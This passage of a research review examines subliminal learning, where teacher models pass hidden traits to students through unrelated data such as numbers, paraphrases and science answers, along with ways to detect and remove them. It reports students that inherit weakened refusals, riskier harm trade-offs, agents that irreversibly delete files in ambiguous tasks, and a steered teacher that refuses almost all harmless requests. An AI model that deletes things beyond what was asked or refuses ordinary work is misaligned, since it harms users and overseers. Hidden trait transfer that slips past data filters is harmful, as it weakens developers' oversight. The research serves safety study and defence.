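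1. The change d in the teacher's weights alters its output on the number request by about Jd, where J records how strongly each weight affects each part of that output.
2. The student still has the original weights, so the gap between its output and the teacher's is also Jd.
3. Gradient descent closes this gap by moving the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ translates a gap in the output back into changes to the weights.
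4. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is d · JᵀJd, which equals |Jd|². A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher.

A model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates the argument. Its owl score is 2a − b, and its output on number requests is a + b. Training the teacher to love owls changes the weights by 2 and −1, which raises its owl score by 5 and happens to raise its number output by 1. The student is trained only to raise its number output by 1. Gradient descent does this by adding 0.5 to each weight, which also raises the student's owl score by 0.5.

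If the number output were a + 3b instead, the teacher's training would lower it by 1. To match this, the student would change its weights by −0.1 and −0.3, which would still raise its owl score by 0.1. But the owl score isn't guaranteed to rise in a student with different internals. If that student's number output were a − b and its owl score were b, then raising the number output by 1 would lower its owl score by 0.5.

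In these examples, the student with shared weights picks up a tenth or a fiftieth of the teacher's five points. The theorem establishes only the direction of the student's move, so the move could be too small to notice.

The proof also covers only one small step. That step changes the student's weights, and therefore J, so the overlap could turn negative afterward. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full training run, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

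Although the student never saw a digit or a digit label during training, it classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. All thirteen outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so training the teacher on digits also changed its meaningless outputs. By matching those outputs, the student partly reconstructed the teacher's hidden layers.

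Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of each training step with the direction that would have improved digit reading most. The overlap was positive on 78% of steps but tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they removed the overlap from every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. In this network, almost all of the transfer therefore came from a very small overlap repeated over many steps.

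### Where the signal is and what the student learns

The theorem doesn't explain how love of owls shows up in a list of numbers, or why some traits fail to transfer. An early suggestion was that the model links certain numbers with certain animals, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. But Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still transferred when they trained students only on numbers without such links, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

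Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions where two teachers with different favourites would write different next tokens. Training on those positions alone preserved transfer, and leaving them out weakened it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how concentrated the signal is by comparing each token's probability under owl-loving and neutral prompts. In 7,288 replies from an owl-loving Qwen teacher, the five most affected tokens accounted for an average of 67% of a reply's total difference. For a teacher prompted to give malicious responses, the share was 71%.

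People and filters find nothing in the data because each token is an ordinary number. Divergence tokens are small-scale close calls, because a slight preference for owls can change the next number only where two numbers were almost equally likely.

The signal can also be spread out, with many numbers each having a small influence on an unrelated preference. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained a small Llama model on random numbers that no model had written, leaving out a tenth of them each time. The rate at which the model named elephants ranged from 1% to 50% depending on which tenth they left out, and it changed gradually from one tenth to the next. This result is preliminary, and it doesn't contradict Schrodi and colleagues, because without a teacher there are no divergence tokens in the strict sense.

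Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the text, but not how a choice between two numbers leads to a preference for owls. Blank and colleagues propose an explanation based on steering vectors. While a language model reads, its layers hold long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can shift the model's behaviour, for example towards talking about cats.

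Researchers gave a model the same requests for numbers with and without an instruction to love an animal, and averaged the difference in its activations to get the teacher's vector. They then measured how fine-tuning had changed the student's activations. As training went on, this change aligned more closely with the teacher's vector. For a student trained on neutral numbers, the similarity stayed near 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

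Further tests by Blank and colleagues showed that the vector was a cause of the preference. When they reset the student's activations along this direction, more than half of its preference disappeared. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, but kept the instruction, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference.

The same account explains much of why traits transfer unevenly. A student can learn a vector and still show no new behaviour if that vector has little effect on the model. Across 16 animals, students generally learned a preference better when its vector had a stronger effect when added directly to the model, with a correlation of 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect when added directly, and the students learned none of those preferences.

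It also explains why the transfer fails across base models, because different models represent the same idea in different directions. Steering an OLMo model towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers that a Qwen model with that trait had written.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on numbers to interpret the prompts for an image generator. The generator then drew the student's favourite animal more often. A constant component of the change in the student explained much of the shift in the images, as we would expect if the training acted like a steering vector.

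Two of Blank and colleagues' findings limit how widely the explanations apply. The trait failed to transfer under plain gradient descent, the method the theorem covers, and transferred only with an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Under plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients had outweighed the small, consistent one. The trait also transferred only when they trained a small add-on to the model and kept its other weights fixed. However, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports transfer with add-ons of every size, so the size of the add-on probably matters less than they thought.

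### Hidden lessons in existing data

The third explanation needs no teacher-written data at all. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an observed regularity in how instructions change a model's probabilities:

log P(reply | request, instruction) ≈ φ(instruction) · ψ(request, reply).

Here φ and ψ each turn text into a list of roughly ten thousand numbers, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. An instruction to love owls then corresponds to a direction, and every pair of request and reply points slightly along or against that direction, even if the pair has nothing to do with owls.

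When a teacher is instructed to love owls, its replies shift in the owl direction on average. Each reply contributes very little, but the effect adds up. If the instruction raises the log-probability of a typical reply by 0.01, the total increase over 10,000 replies is 100. Fine-tuning on all of them pushes the student in the same direction, and the student starts to behave as if it had received the instruction.

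By the same reasoning, a biased selection of ordinary data could have a similar effect. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on an existing set of preference pairs. They used a model to find the pairs that best fitted a chosen instruction, discarding any with a visible connection to it. A student trained on pairs selected to fit "respond in Spanish" answered in Spanish, although the pairs contained no Spanish. Other selections gave students a favourite animal or a different persona.

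This matters for developers who use a model to filter or rank human-written training data. The model's dispositions might affect which examples are kept, even though it writes none of them. The examples in the experiment were selected to fit a trait, so the result doesn't show how strong the effect would be in an ordinary quality filter.

The selected data worked on students from other model families. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this by assuming that ψ is roughly the same in every model, but that is hard to reconcile with the owl numbers, whose effect mostly doesn't transfer between models. Perhaps varied human-written text passes on traits through features that many models share, while lists of numbers do so mainly through quirks of one model. Transfer between families through ordinary answers is consistent with this idea, but nobody has established it.

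The log-linear account also explains less about why students learn some animals and not others. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe such experiments as drawing out or amplifying tendencies that the student already had. Blank and colleagues' results for raccoons and frogs are consistent with this, since training has little to draw out when the model barely represents a trait.

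### How much of a trait gets through

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured the transfer of willingness to refuse harmful requests, a trait that matters more than a favourite animal. They weakened refusal in two teachers by subtracting a steering vector, had each teacher answer up to 1,000 harmless questions, and trained students of the same base model on the answers. A control student was trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same questions. GPT-4.1 then judged how often each model responded unsafely to 100 harmful requests.

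The transfer ratio divides the change in the student by the change in the teacher:

(student's unsafe rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − original teacher's rate).

A ratio of 0 means that nothing transferred, and a ratio of 1 means that the student changed as much as its teacher.

| Strength of the change | None | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher, unsafe rate | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
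| Llama-2 student, unsafe rate | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama-2 transfer ratio | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher, unsafe rate | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student, unsafe rate | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The Llama-2 students remained almost as safe as their control until their teacher had almost stopped refusing requests, while the Qwen2.5 students changed along with their teacher from the start. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's earlier safety training made the students resistant to the signal up to a point. The exact ratios are uncertain because the study used one student per setting and 100 requests, but the largest changes are much too big to be due to chance.

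It is less clear that the transfer was subliminal. The teachers wrote ordinary prose, and a teacher that rarely refuses might also give fewer warnings or agree more eagerly when it answers harmless questions. A student could learn these habits from the visible text and carry them over to harmful requests. The study also lacks a control in which the teacher's activations shift by the same amount in a random direction, so some of the damage might come from any shift of that size, whatever its direction.

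*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) controlled the content of the training text much more strictly. The teachers, again copies of GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for one animal, only paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words connected with the animal. The table shows how much more often students named the animal than control students, whose teacher had no favourite animal and paraphrased the same sentences.

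| Teacher's favourite | Increase after training on paraphrases |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.1 points |

The preference for owls rose 48 points over the baseline in the number experiment but barely changed here. How much of a trait transfers therefore depends on the kind of data as well as on the trait and the model.

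The teachers also paraphrased sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students' preference for the animal still rose by about as much as before, 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults didn't make students like the animals less, so the insults themselves evidently had little effect on preference. The result therefore doesn't show that the signal can overcome a strong opposing message.

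### Finding and removing hidden traits

Developers usually remove unwanted behaviour from training data by deleting the examples that show it, but in subliminal learning there are no such examples to delete. This filtering often works "surprisingly poorly" even on ordinary fine-tuning data, according to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*.

A developer can instead restrict how the student changes. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) proposes liminal training, which penalises the student for moving away from its original predictions. The penalty is strongest in the first pass through the data and then fades to zero. The researchers trained five models on mathematics solutions from teachers with a preference for a particular animal.

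| Training | Change in probability of naming the animal | Gain in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, neutral teacher | −0.2 points | 25.2 points |
| Ordinary, animal-loving teacher | +3.3 points | 23.0 points |
| Liminal, animal-loving teacher | +0.9 points | 22.2 points |

The method removed about three-quarters of the average change with little loss in mathematics performance, although Llama-3-8B lost 7 points of its gain. Paraphrasing the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers worked less reliably. Individual runs varied a lot. In some, the preference rose sharply and then faded, and in others the student moved away from the teacher's animal, often one that the model had already preferred. Measuring only at the end of training can therefore miss a trait that was strong halfway through.

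Liminal training did little to stop trait transfer in the digit-reading network, lowering the student's accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. Kitkana and Arora found that it slowed the transfer early on, but the transfer sped up again as the penalty faded. It might only delay transfer in language models too, so a developer who uses it still has to test the finished student.

Such a test is hard to design when the developer doesn't know what to look for. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that makes the training data most probable. In theory, this is the prompt the teacher had. On number data from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the method produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while most of the other search methods they tried never did.

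The search also found the animal in data from which students had learned nothing. Since the data contained the information, Hu and colleagues conclude that some failures of transfer come from how researchers train the student. This qualifies Blank and colleagues' explanation, in which the trait's representation determines whether it transfers. For developers, it means a dataset can be harmless to one student and still carry a trait that another would learn.

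In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and look for a change in the weights that all these students share. Suppose the weights of four students move by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in the direction of a trait, and by 0, 8, 2 and 6 in the direction of mathematical skill. The skill has the larger average, 4 against 1, but varies far more. Dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and 0.4 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

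The developer can then exaggerate the suspicious direction to see what it does, and subtract it if it is unwanted. In tests with animal preferences, subtracting the direction suppressed the trait with almost no effect on task performance. But the method assumes that the trait is irrelevant to the tasks. A teacher's attitude to risk would be relevant if the datasets included requests that the teacher had to permit or refuse.

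Amjith and colleagues' "weight lens" needs only one trained model. It identified the hidden preference of nearly every student from the student's weights, including preferences that never appeared in generated images. All three detection methods have succeeded mainly at detecting favourite animals, which have short, familiar names. A habit of reading "facilitating" slightly too broadly would be harder to describe, even for someone who had found it.

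### Broad leanings and particular rulings

"What is your favourite animal?" resembles a borderline case in that it has no correct answer and the original model answers it differently on different occasions. Subliminal learning can change how a model settles such a question. However, the owl-loving teacher had a one-sided preference, and its student moved most of the way towards it. This result doesn't show whether a student would preserve a teacher's 60–40 split.

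A broad leaning could still affect many borderline rulings at once, for example if a permissive teacher's unrelated data raised a student's log-odds of permitting any request by 0.5.

| Chance of permitting before | Chance of permitting after |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 99% | 99.4% |

The borderline cases shift by 11 or 12 points, and the most likely ruling changes in one of them, while the clear cases hardly change. A safety test with 100 clearly harmful requests, like the one König and colleagues used, would probably miss this. Their Llama-2 students that still refused almost everything might therefore already have become more lenient on borderline requests. Real leanings need not shift every request equally. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Tang and Yen's students, whose judgments on workplace dilemmas changed without a consistent change on plainly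 harmful requests.

The theorem guarantees that one small step won't make the student worse overall at what the teacher trained on, but it doesn't guarantee that the student will reproduce particular rulings. If the teacher learned 100 separate rulings, the student's average loss on them can't rise, but the student could move away from the teacher on 30 of them as long as it moved closer on the rest.

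The steering-vector account also suggests that broad traits are more likely to be passed on than narrow ones. A general tendency to permit or refuse probably has its own strong direction in the model, whereas a ruling on lock-picking instructions probably doesn't. The opinion experiment by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this. Teachers with opposing opinions differed more than twice as much on questions covered in their training as on other questions, but their students differed by similar amounts on both.

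Hu and colleagues' theoretical result suggests, by contrast, that number data could carry individual rulings. If the data can identify the teacher's exact prompt, then a prompt that spelled out rulings on 50 borderline requests would leave some trace of all 50. To find out whether students learn these rulings, researchers could have two teachers permit the same share of requests but rule oppositely on each one, train students on numbers from each teacher, and compare the students' rulings on each request. If the students differed no more than two students of the same teacher do, only the overall tendency to permit or refuse would have passed through the numbers.

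## Safety trade-offs passed on through ordinary answers

If a leaning can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data, a reckless or cautious teacher could change a student's safety judgments without either model discussing safety. Tang and Yen tested this in their imprinting study of October 2026. The teacher models answered science questions, and the student models then had to choose between a business goal and the safety of the people it affected.

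### Scoring the choice

The test comes from *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025). Each scenario puts a model in charge of an operation and offers it two options. In one scenario, the model runs a delivery fleet and can either keep its current routes or switch to faster ones that would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of such scenarios in which the model takes the safe option.

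A model could score 100% on harm avoidance just by rejecting any option with a drawback. The test therefore includes control scenarios in which only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture are at risk, and the benefit clearly outweighs the damage. Control pragmatism is the share of these in which the model pursues its goal. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, avoided harm to people in 96% of scenarios but pursued the goal in only 13% of the control scenarios. GPT-4o avoided harm in 44% and pursued the goal in 97% of the controls.

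The 25 people who checked the scenarios judged which option was more harmful and how realistic the situation seemed. They didn't say which option they would take, so a higher score doesn't always mean better judgment. Every delivery company accepts some risk to pedestrians, and reasonable people could disagree about whether this risk is too large. The scenarios are therefore a fair approximation of borderline cases in which goals conflict.

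### Two teachers that disagree about risk

To make the teachers, Tang and Yen had another model write 22 unfinished sentences, each with a cautious ending and a bold one. For example, when a change carries a two percent chance of injury, the speaker in the cautious ending holds the change until the risk is gone, while the speaker in the bold one treats two percent as low enough to proceed. One copy of Qwen3-32B learned the cautious endings and another learned the bold ones. During training, the researchers also pushed each copy's activations towards the opposite ending, so that it had to learn to resist the push. A neutral copy learned endings about matters such as whether to record distances in metres or feet.

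The neutral copy controls for effects of the training format, which had distorted the results of a pilot. In that pilot, a model trained to agree or disagree with statements about personality chose the harmful option 26 percentage points more often than before training. But a control model trained on unrelated statements in the same format chose it 18 points more often. Because most of the shift came from the format, the researchers abandoned that format.

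In the final version, the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%, a gap of 31.4 points. Their scores on a broad exam differed by half a point. The teachers then answered questions from a pool of 16,364 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the researchers kept the 6,943 that all four versions of the model had answered correctly at least once.

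Each student learned from one teacher's correct answers to these questions. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Granite-4.1-8B and Ministral-8B, none of which shares a base model with the teachers. The researchers repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, whose harm avoidance differed by 26.8 points.

### What the students learned

The table gives each student's harm avoidance before distillation and after learning from each teacher. The gap is the difference between the students of the two opposed teachers.

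| Teachers | Student | Before | Harm-accepting teacher | Untouched teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap | Share of the teachers' gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 31% | 46% | 59% | 27.7 points | 88% |
| Qwen | Granite-4.1-8B | 24% | 28% | 45% | 52% | 23.5 points | 75% |
| Qwen | Ministral-8B | 14% | 19% | 25% | 34% | 15.2 points | 48% |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 31% | 27% | 44% | 13.6 points | 51% |
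| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14% | 10% | 11% | 16% | 6.0 points | 22% |
| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24% | 30% | 31% | 31% | 0.3 points | 1% |

With the Qwen teachers, this is a very large effect for data that never mentions a safety dilemma. Students of politically opposed teachers reproduced only 2% to 9% of the distance between their teachers. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why the effects differ in size, although long worked answers leave more room for a teacher's habits than short ones.

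The figures of 88% and 75% are approximate because the teachers and students may have been tested with different prompts. The students reasoned step by step before choosing. Tang and Yen say their main evaluations worked this way, but they do not say whether this includes the teachers' scores. The prompt could matter a lot, because before distillation Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in about 35% of scenarios when it reasoned first and in 17% when it answered at once. In the pilot, reasoning reduced the effect of the teacher's training from 26 points to 10. If the final teachers answered at once, their gap under a matching prompt could well be smaller than 31.4 points, and the students would have kept an even larger share of it.

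The two figures also come from the most favorable of three training runs. The gap ranged from 18.7 to 27.7 points across runs for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.7 to 23.5 for Granite. The averages, 74% and 62% of the teachers' gap respectively, are better estimates. The absolute levels are less reliable than the gaps, because Simhi and colleagues measured the unmodified Qwen3-32B at 20.5%, while Tang and Yen measured it at 50.6%.

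Distillation also changed the students in ways unrelated to the teachers' special training. All three became more harm-avoidant after learning from the Qwen model without that training. Granite and Ministral became slightly more harm-avoidant than before even with the harm-accepting teacher. Someone who tested Granite only before and after distillation would have concluded that this teacher made it safer.

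After training on the harm-avoiding teacher's outputs, Granite's control pragmatism fell from 95% to 82%, meaning it also became more willing to give up its goal to save furniture. The students seem to have inherited a different weight on harm in general, rather than simply better judgment.

Two Granite students' answers to the delivery scenario illustrate this. Both listed the same savings and the same risk to pedestrians. The student of the harm-accepting teacher called the risk acceptable, partly because other companies had already taken it. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher prioritized a duty to protect people and kept the slower routes.

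The Mistral results are much weaker, and nobody has explained why. A common origin evidently isn't enough, since Ministral comes from the same company as the Mistral teachers and kept only 22% of their gap. It isn't necessary either, since Granite followed the Qwen teachers closely. Preferences hidden in number lists mostly failed to transfer between base models, so worked answers in ordinary language may pass a leaning on to a wider range of models.

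### Plain refusals

The two Qwen teachers complied with plainly harmful requests at nearly the same rates, 5.5% and 5.0% on one set and 31% each on another. Their students had almost no difference to inherit, so the lack of a consistent difference between the students does not show that refusals fail to pass from teacher to student. The teacher models in König and colleagues' study did differ in their refusals, and their students inherited the difference, at least when it was large.

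As a side effect, distillation changed refusal rates more than the choice of teacher did. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 12.5% of the first set before training and with 20.5% to 22% afterwards, whichever Qwen teacher it had learned from. Granite complied less often after training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks reduced refusals across several model families, and that the template used to format the prompts made the reduction larger.

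### What carries the difference

Earlier research had found that divergence tokens carry hidden preferences in number lists. In the worked answers, these tokens made up about 2% of positions. Tang and Yen retrained the students with learning turned off at those positions, and then with it turned off at an equal number of random positions instead.

| Positions left out | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Gap, Granite-4.1-8B |
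|---|---|---|
| none | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| random | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

A tiny part of the text therefore accounted for more than half of the effect in Granite and over a quarter of it in Qwen2.5-7B. The definition counts only positions where the teachers' most likely words differ, so smaller differences in probability elsewhere could explain much of the rest.

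"Spread", "how" and "round" were often divergence tokens in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, as were "hold", "outcome" and "alone" in the harm-avoiding teacher's. These words look harmless, but each also appears in the endings its teacher had learned. The bold endings include "round the risk down", and a cautious one begins with "hold the change".

Tang and Yen do not draw this connection, but it suggests that the 22 sentences shaped the teachers' wording as well as their priorities. A teacher whose attitude to risk came from years of ordinary development might leave a weaker trace, or at least a different one.

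The effect persisted after paraphrasing. The researchers had each of the three untrained students rewrite the teachers' answers, then trained all three students on each version. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still the more cautious one. The gap ranged from 3.7 points when Ministral learned from its own paraphrases to 26.5 when Qwen2.5-7B learned from Granite's. When Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, about two-thirds of the words it took from divergence positions were also divergence tokens in the new text.

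The models that rewrote the teachers' answers also influenced the student. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance rose by 18.6 points when it learned from the untouched teacher's answers as rewritten by Granite, but fell by 14.5 points when Ministral rewrote them. This 33-point difference is larger than the gap between the two opposed teachers. A developer who uses a second model to clean training data may therefore pass that model's safety trade-offs on to the student.

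The leaning passed to students even through on-policy distillation on the same questions, where the teacher only scored the student's own answers and supplied no text. Averaged over three runs, students of the two opposed teachers differed by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite, about a third and just under half of the gaps from training on written answers. The on-policy training also took much smaller steps, which may explain the smaller gaps, so this doesn't show that scoring is inherently safer. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher, since the harm-avoiding teacher had about the same effect as the untouched teacher.

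### Later safety training

Safety training after distillation might remove what the teacher passed on, so the table compares students of the harm-accepting teacher with students of the untouched teacher after several kinds of further training. "General" preference optimisation used pairs of answers to potentially harmful requests, with the safer answer marked as better. The "targeted" version used dilemmas like those in the test.

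| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B: untouched teacher | Qwen2.5-7B: harm-accepting teacher | Granite: untouched teacher | Granite: harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.6% | 31.0% | 44.7% | 28.0% |
| general preference optimisation | 52.1% | 39.3% | 72.5% | 65.5% |
| targeted preference optimisation | 54.0% | 38.9% | 62.6% | 55.0% |
| fine-tuning on safety answers | 3.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% | 4.1% |

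Preference optimisation made every student more harm-avoidant but did not close the gap between them. For Granite, the gap shrank by more than half. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 14.6 points to 12.8 with general pairs and did not shrink with targeted ones. The training would have passed a test that only checked whether the student had become safer, even though a gap remained.

Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 answers from a safety dataset nearly erased the difference by eliminating harm avoidance in all four students. In one test, they also complied with at least 60% of the harmful requests, up from at most 21%. In the opinion experiments, too, fine-tuning could replace a leaning that preference optimisation only adjusted.

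Changing the mixture of teachers worked better. When half of the answers came from the untouched teacher and half from the harm-accepting one, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a student taught by the untouched teacher alone. For Granite, the untouched teacher had to supply three-quarters of the answers. This remedy takes few resources, but the developer must first suspect the teacher.

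### Agents that delete things

Choosing between two lettered options is very different from acting as an agent. Tang and Yen also gave their students tools and tested whether they switched to a harmful one when the safe method kept failing. Among scenarios in which the student used any tool, Qwen2.5-7B chose the harmful one 31% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 26% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the rates were 75% and 68%. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised all these rates by 12 to 17 points, more than the 5- to 7-point difference between teachers.

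Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a larger effect with a cruder teacher. They trained it on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. The researchers threw out every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "purge" and trained a student on the rest. They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete the item or do something reversible, such as archiving it or flagging it for review.

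| Model, used as both teacher and student | Chose a destructive action before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 3.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 6.6% | 22.8% |

The effect seems to shrink as models grow, but the evidence for that is poor. The smallest model comes from a different family, and its 35.5% is the average of three training runs that gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%, a spread far wider than the differences between sizes. The researchers also had another model check the filtered plans, and it removed one of the 1,200. Retraining without that plan moved one student from 8.8% to 27.8%.

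Part of the effect came from the form of the plans. The teacher wrote short plans that committed to one action immediately, and a student that copies this habit will sometimes commit to a destructive one. To separate the effect of this form from that of the teacher's destructive choices, the researchers trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of each deletion. Its students chose a destructive action in 6.9% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the original teacher's students. When students could investigate first and their actions took effect, the original teacher's students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control students and 6.4% for the untrained model.

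It is unclear how the leaning got through the filter. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the plans from the deletion-prone 8-billion-parameter teacher but almost none from the control teachers, so the selection of plans could have carried a signal. But the leaning also transferred in the larger models, where the filter removed few plans. The surviving plans were, if anything, more cautious than the control plans, so the student did not simply copy the actions it saw.

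Students showed the inherited habit of destructive action mainly where the instructions left the choice open. When a prompt ruled out destruction, for example because an account was under a legal hold, they acted destructively in 0% to 3% of tasks in almost every condition, with one exception at 14.1%. However, before distillation, the 8-billion-parameter model had avoided deletion in almost 99% of the "ambiguous" tasks, so these were hardly borderline for it until distillation made its choices mixed.

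### Refusals tied to a rare condition

A teacher model's general willingness to delete things or accept risk can show up almost anywhere in its outputs, but many of its careful judgments apply only to specific kinds of requests. For example, a teacher might give lock-picking instructions freely unless the person mentions a former partner's home, and requests that mention one may never appear in the student's training data.

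Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, studied an artificial version of this. They trained teachers to refuse whenever a request met a rare, arbitrary condition and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers learned this almost perfectly. When the condition was present, students that learned from the teachers' sampled text refused 1.7% of the time, compared with 2.2% for untrained models, so they did not inherit the behavior. Students that learned from the teachers' full probabilities refused about 20% of the time on average, and 85.5% in the most extreme case.

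When the condition is absent, a sampled answer from such a teacher looks like another model's. But the teacher may still assign a slightly higher probability to a refusal than another model would, even though it almost never writes one. Soft labels can preserve this tendency, which the developer doesn't want, in the same way that they preserve a 60–40 split.

The same study found that exam knowledge passed from teacher to student by every route, including number lists, and the researchers contrast this broad property with the narrow refusals. The evidence that exam knowledge passes so broadly is uneven. On one science exam, a small student gained 3.5 points from the number lists of a teacher trained on the exam and 2.0 points from an ordinary teacher's lists, a difference of three answers out of 198. On another exam the difference was a more convincing 8.9 points, but the researchers ran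 most of the experiments only once.

Dang and colleagues also tried a conditional teacher, which was meant to delete things only in a special circumstance. Its students inherited none of the behaviour. But in two of three runs, the teacher itself deleted things in at most about a third of the cases where it was supposed to, so there was less to inherit.

### A teacher that refused everything

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) complicates the generalization that broad leanings pass more readily than narrow conditional rulings, because its teacher had about the broadest leaning possible. Li, An and colleagues made the teacher by adding a refusal direction to a model's activations. It refused between 96.5% and 100% of 805 harmless requests, including questions about who Larry Page was and how to clean a showerhead.

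Each student was the same model as its teacher, but without the added direction. It wrote its own answers to 100 harmful prompts, and the teacher scored them. The loss covered only 50 tokens associated with refusal, such as "illegal" and "sorry". After training, the students refused 1.2% to 4.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before.

The results for the two Llama students are weak evidence here, because those students learned little from their teachers overall. The average success rate of harmful requests against Llama-3-8B fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%, while the rate against its teacher was zero. The two Qwen students are more informative, since they moved about 70% of the way to their teachers on harmful requests but less than 2% of the way on harmless ones.

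Several features of the training could explain this. The teacher never scored an answer to a harmless request, the loss left out almost all of the vocabulary, and the student could already tell the two kinds of request apart. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) makes the related point that when the teacher is a prompted or steered copy of the student, the student's gains are limited by how safe that copy is. Such a student mostly learns to use a distinction it can already make. The experiment does not show which of these features prevented the over-refusal.

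### Does breadth explain what passes?

Breadth matters mainly because it determines how often a teacher's leaning affects the training signal. A general attitude to risk can change word choices in thousands of science answers, while a ruling that depends on a rare condition affects almost none of them. On this account, the behaviour of SafeSteer's teacher was broad, but the researchers let only a narrow part of it reach the student. The conditional refusals were narrow, but the student still acquired them when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities. The jet-tagging result also fits, because those students learned from their teachers' probabilities on the same kind of task and inherited their mistakes on particular jets.

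The account is incomplete. Granite picked up most of the Qwen teachers' attitude to harm but almost none of the Mistral teachers', although both pairs of teachers had learned from the same 22 sentences. Something about the match between teacher and student must also matter.

The contrast is also partly due to how researchers measure it. Harm avoidance is a rate over about a thousand dilemmas, so it can detect only a broad leaning. Tang and Yen do not report whether a student took the risk in the same scenarios as its teacher.

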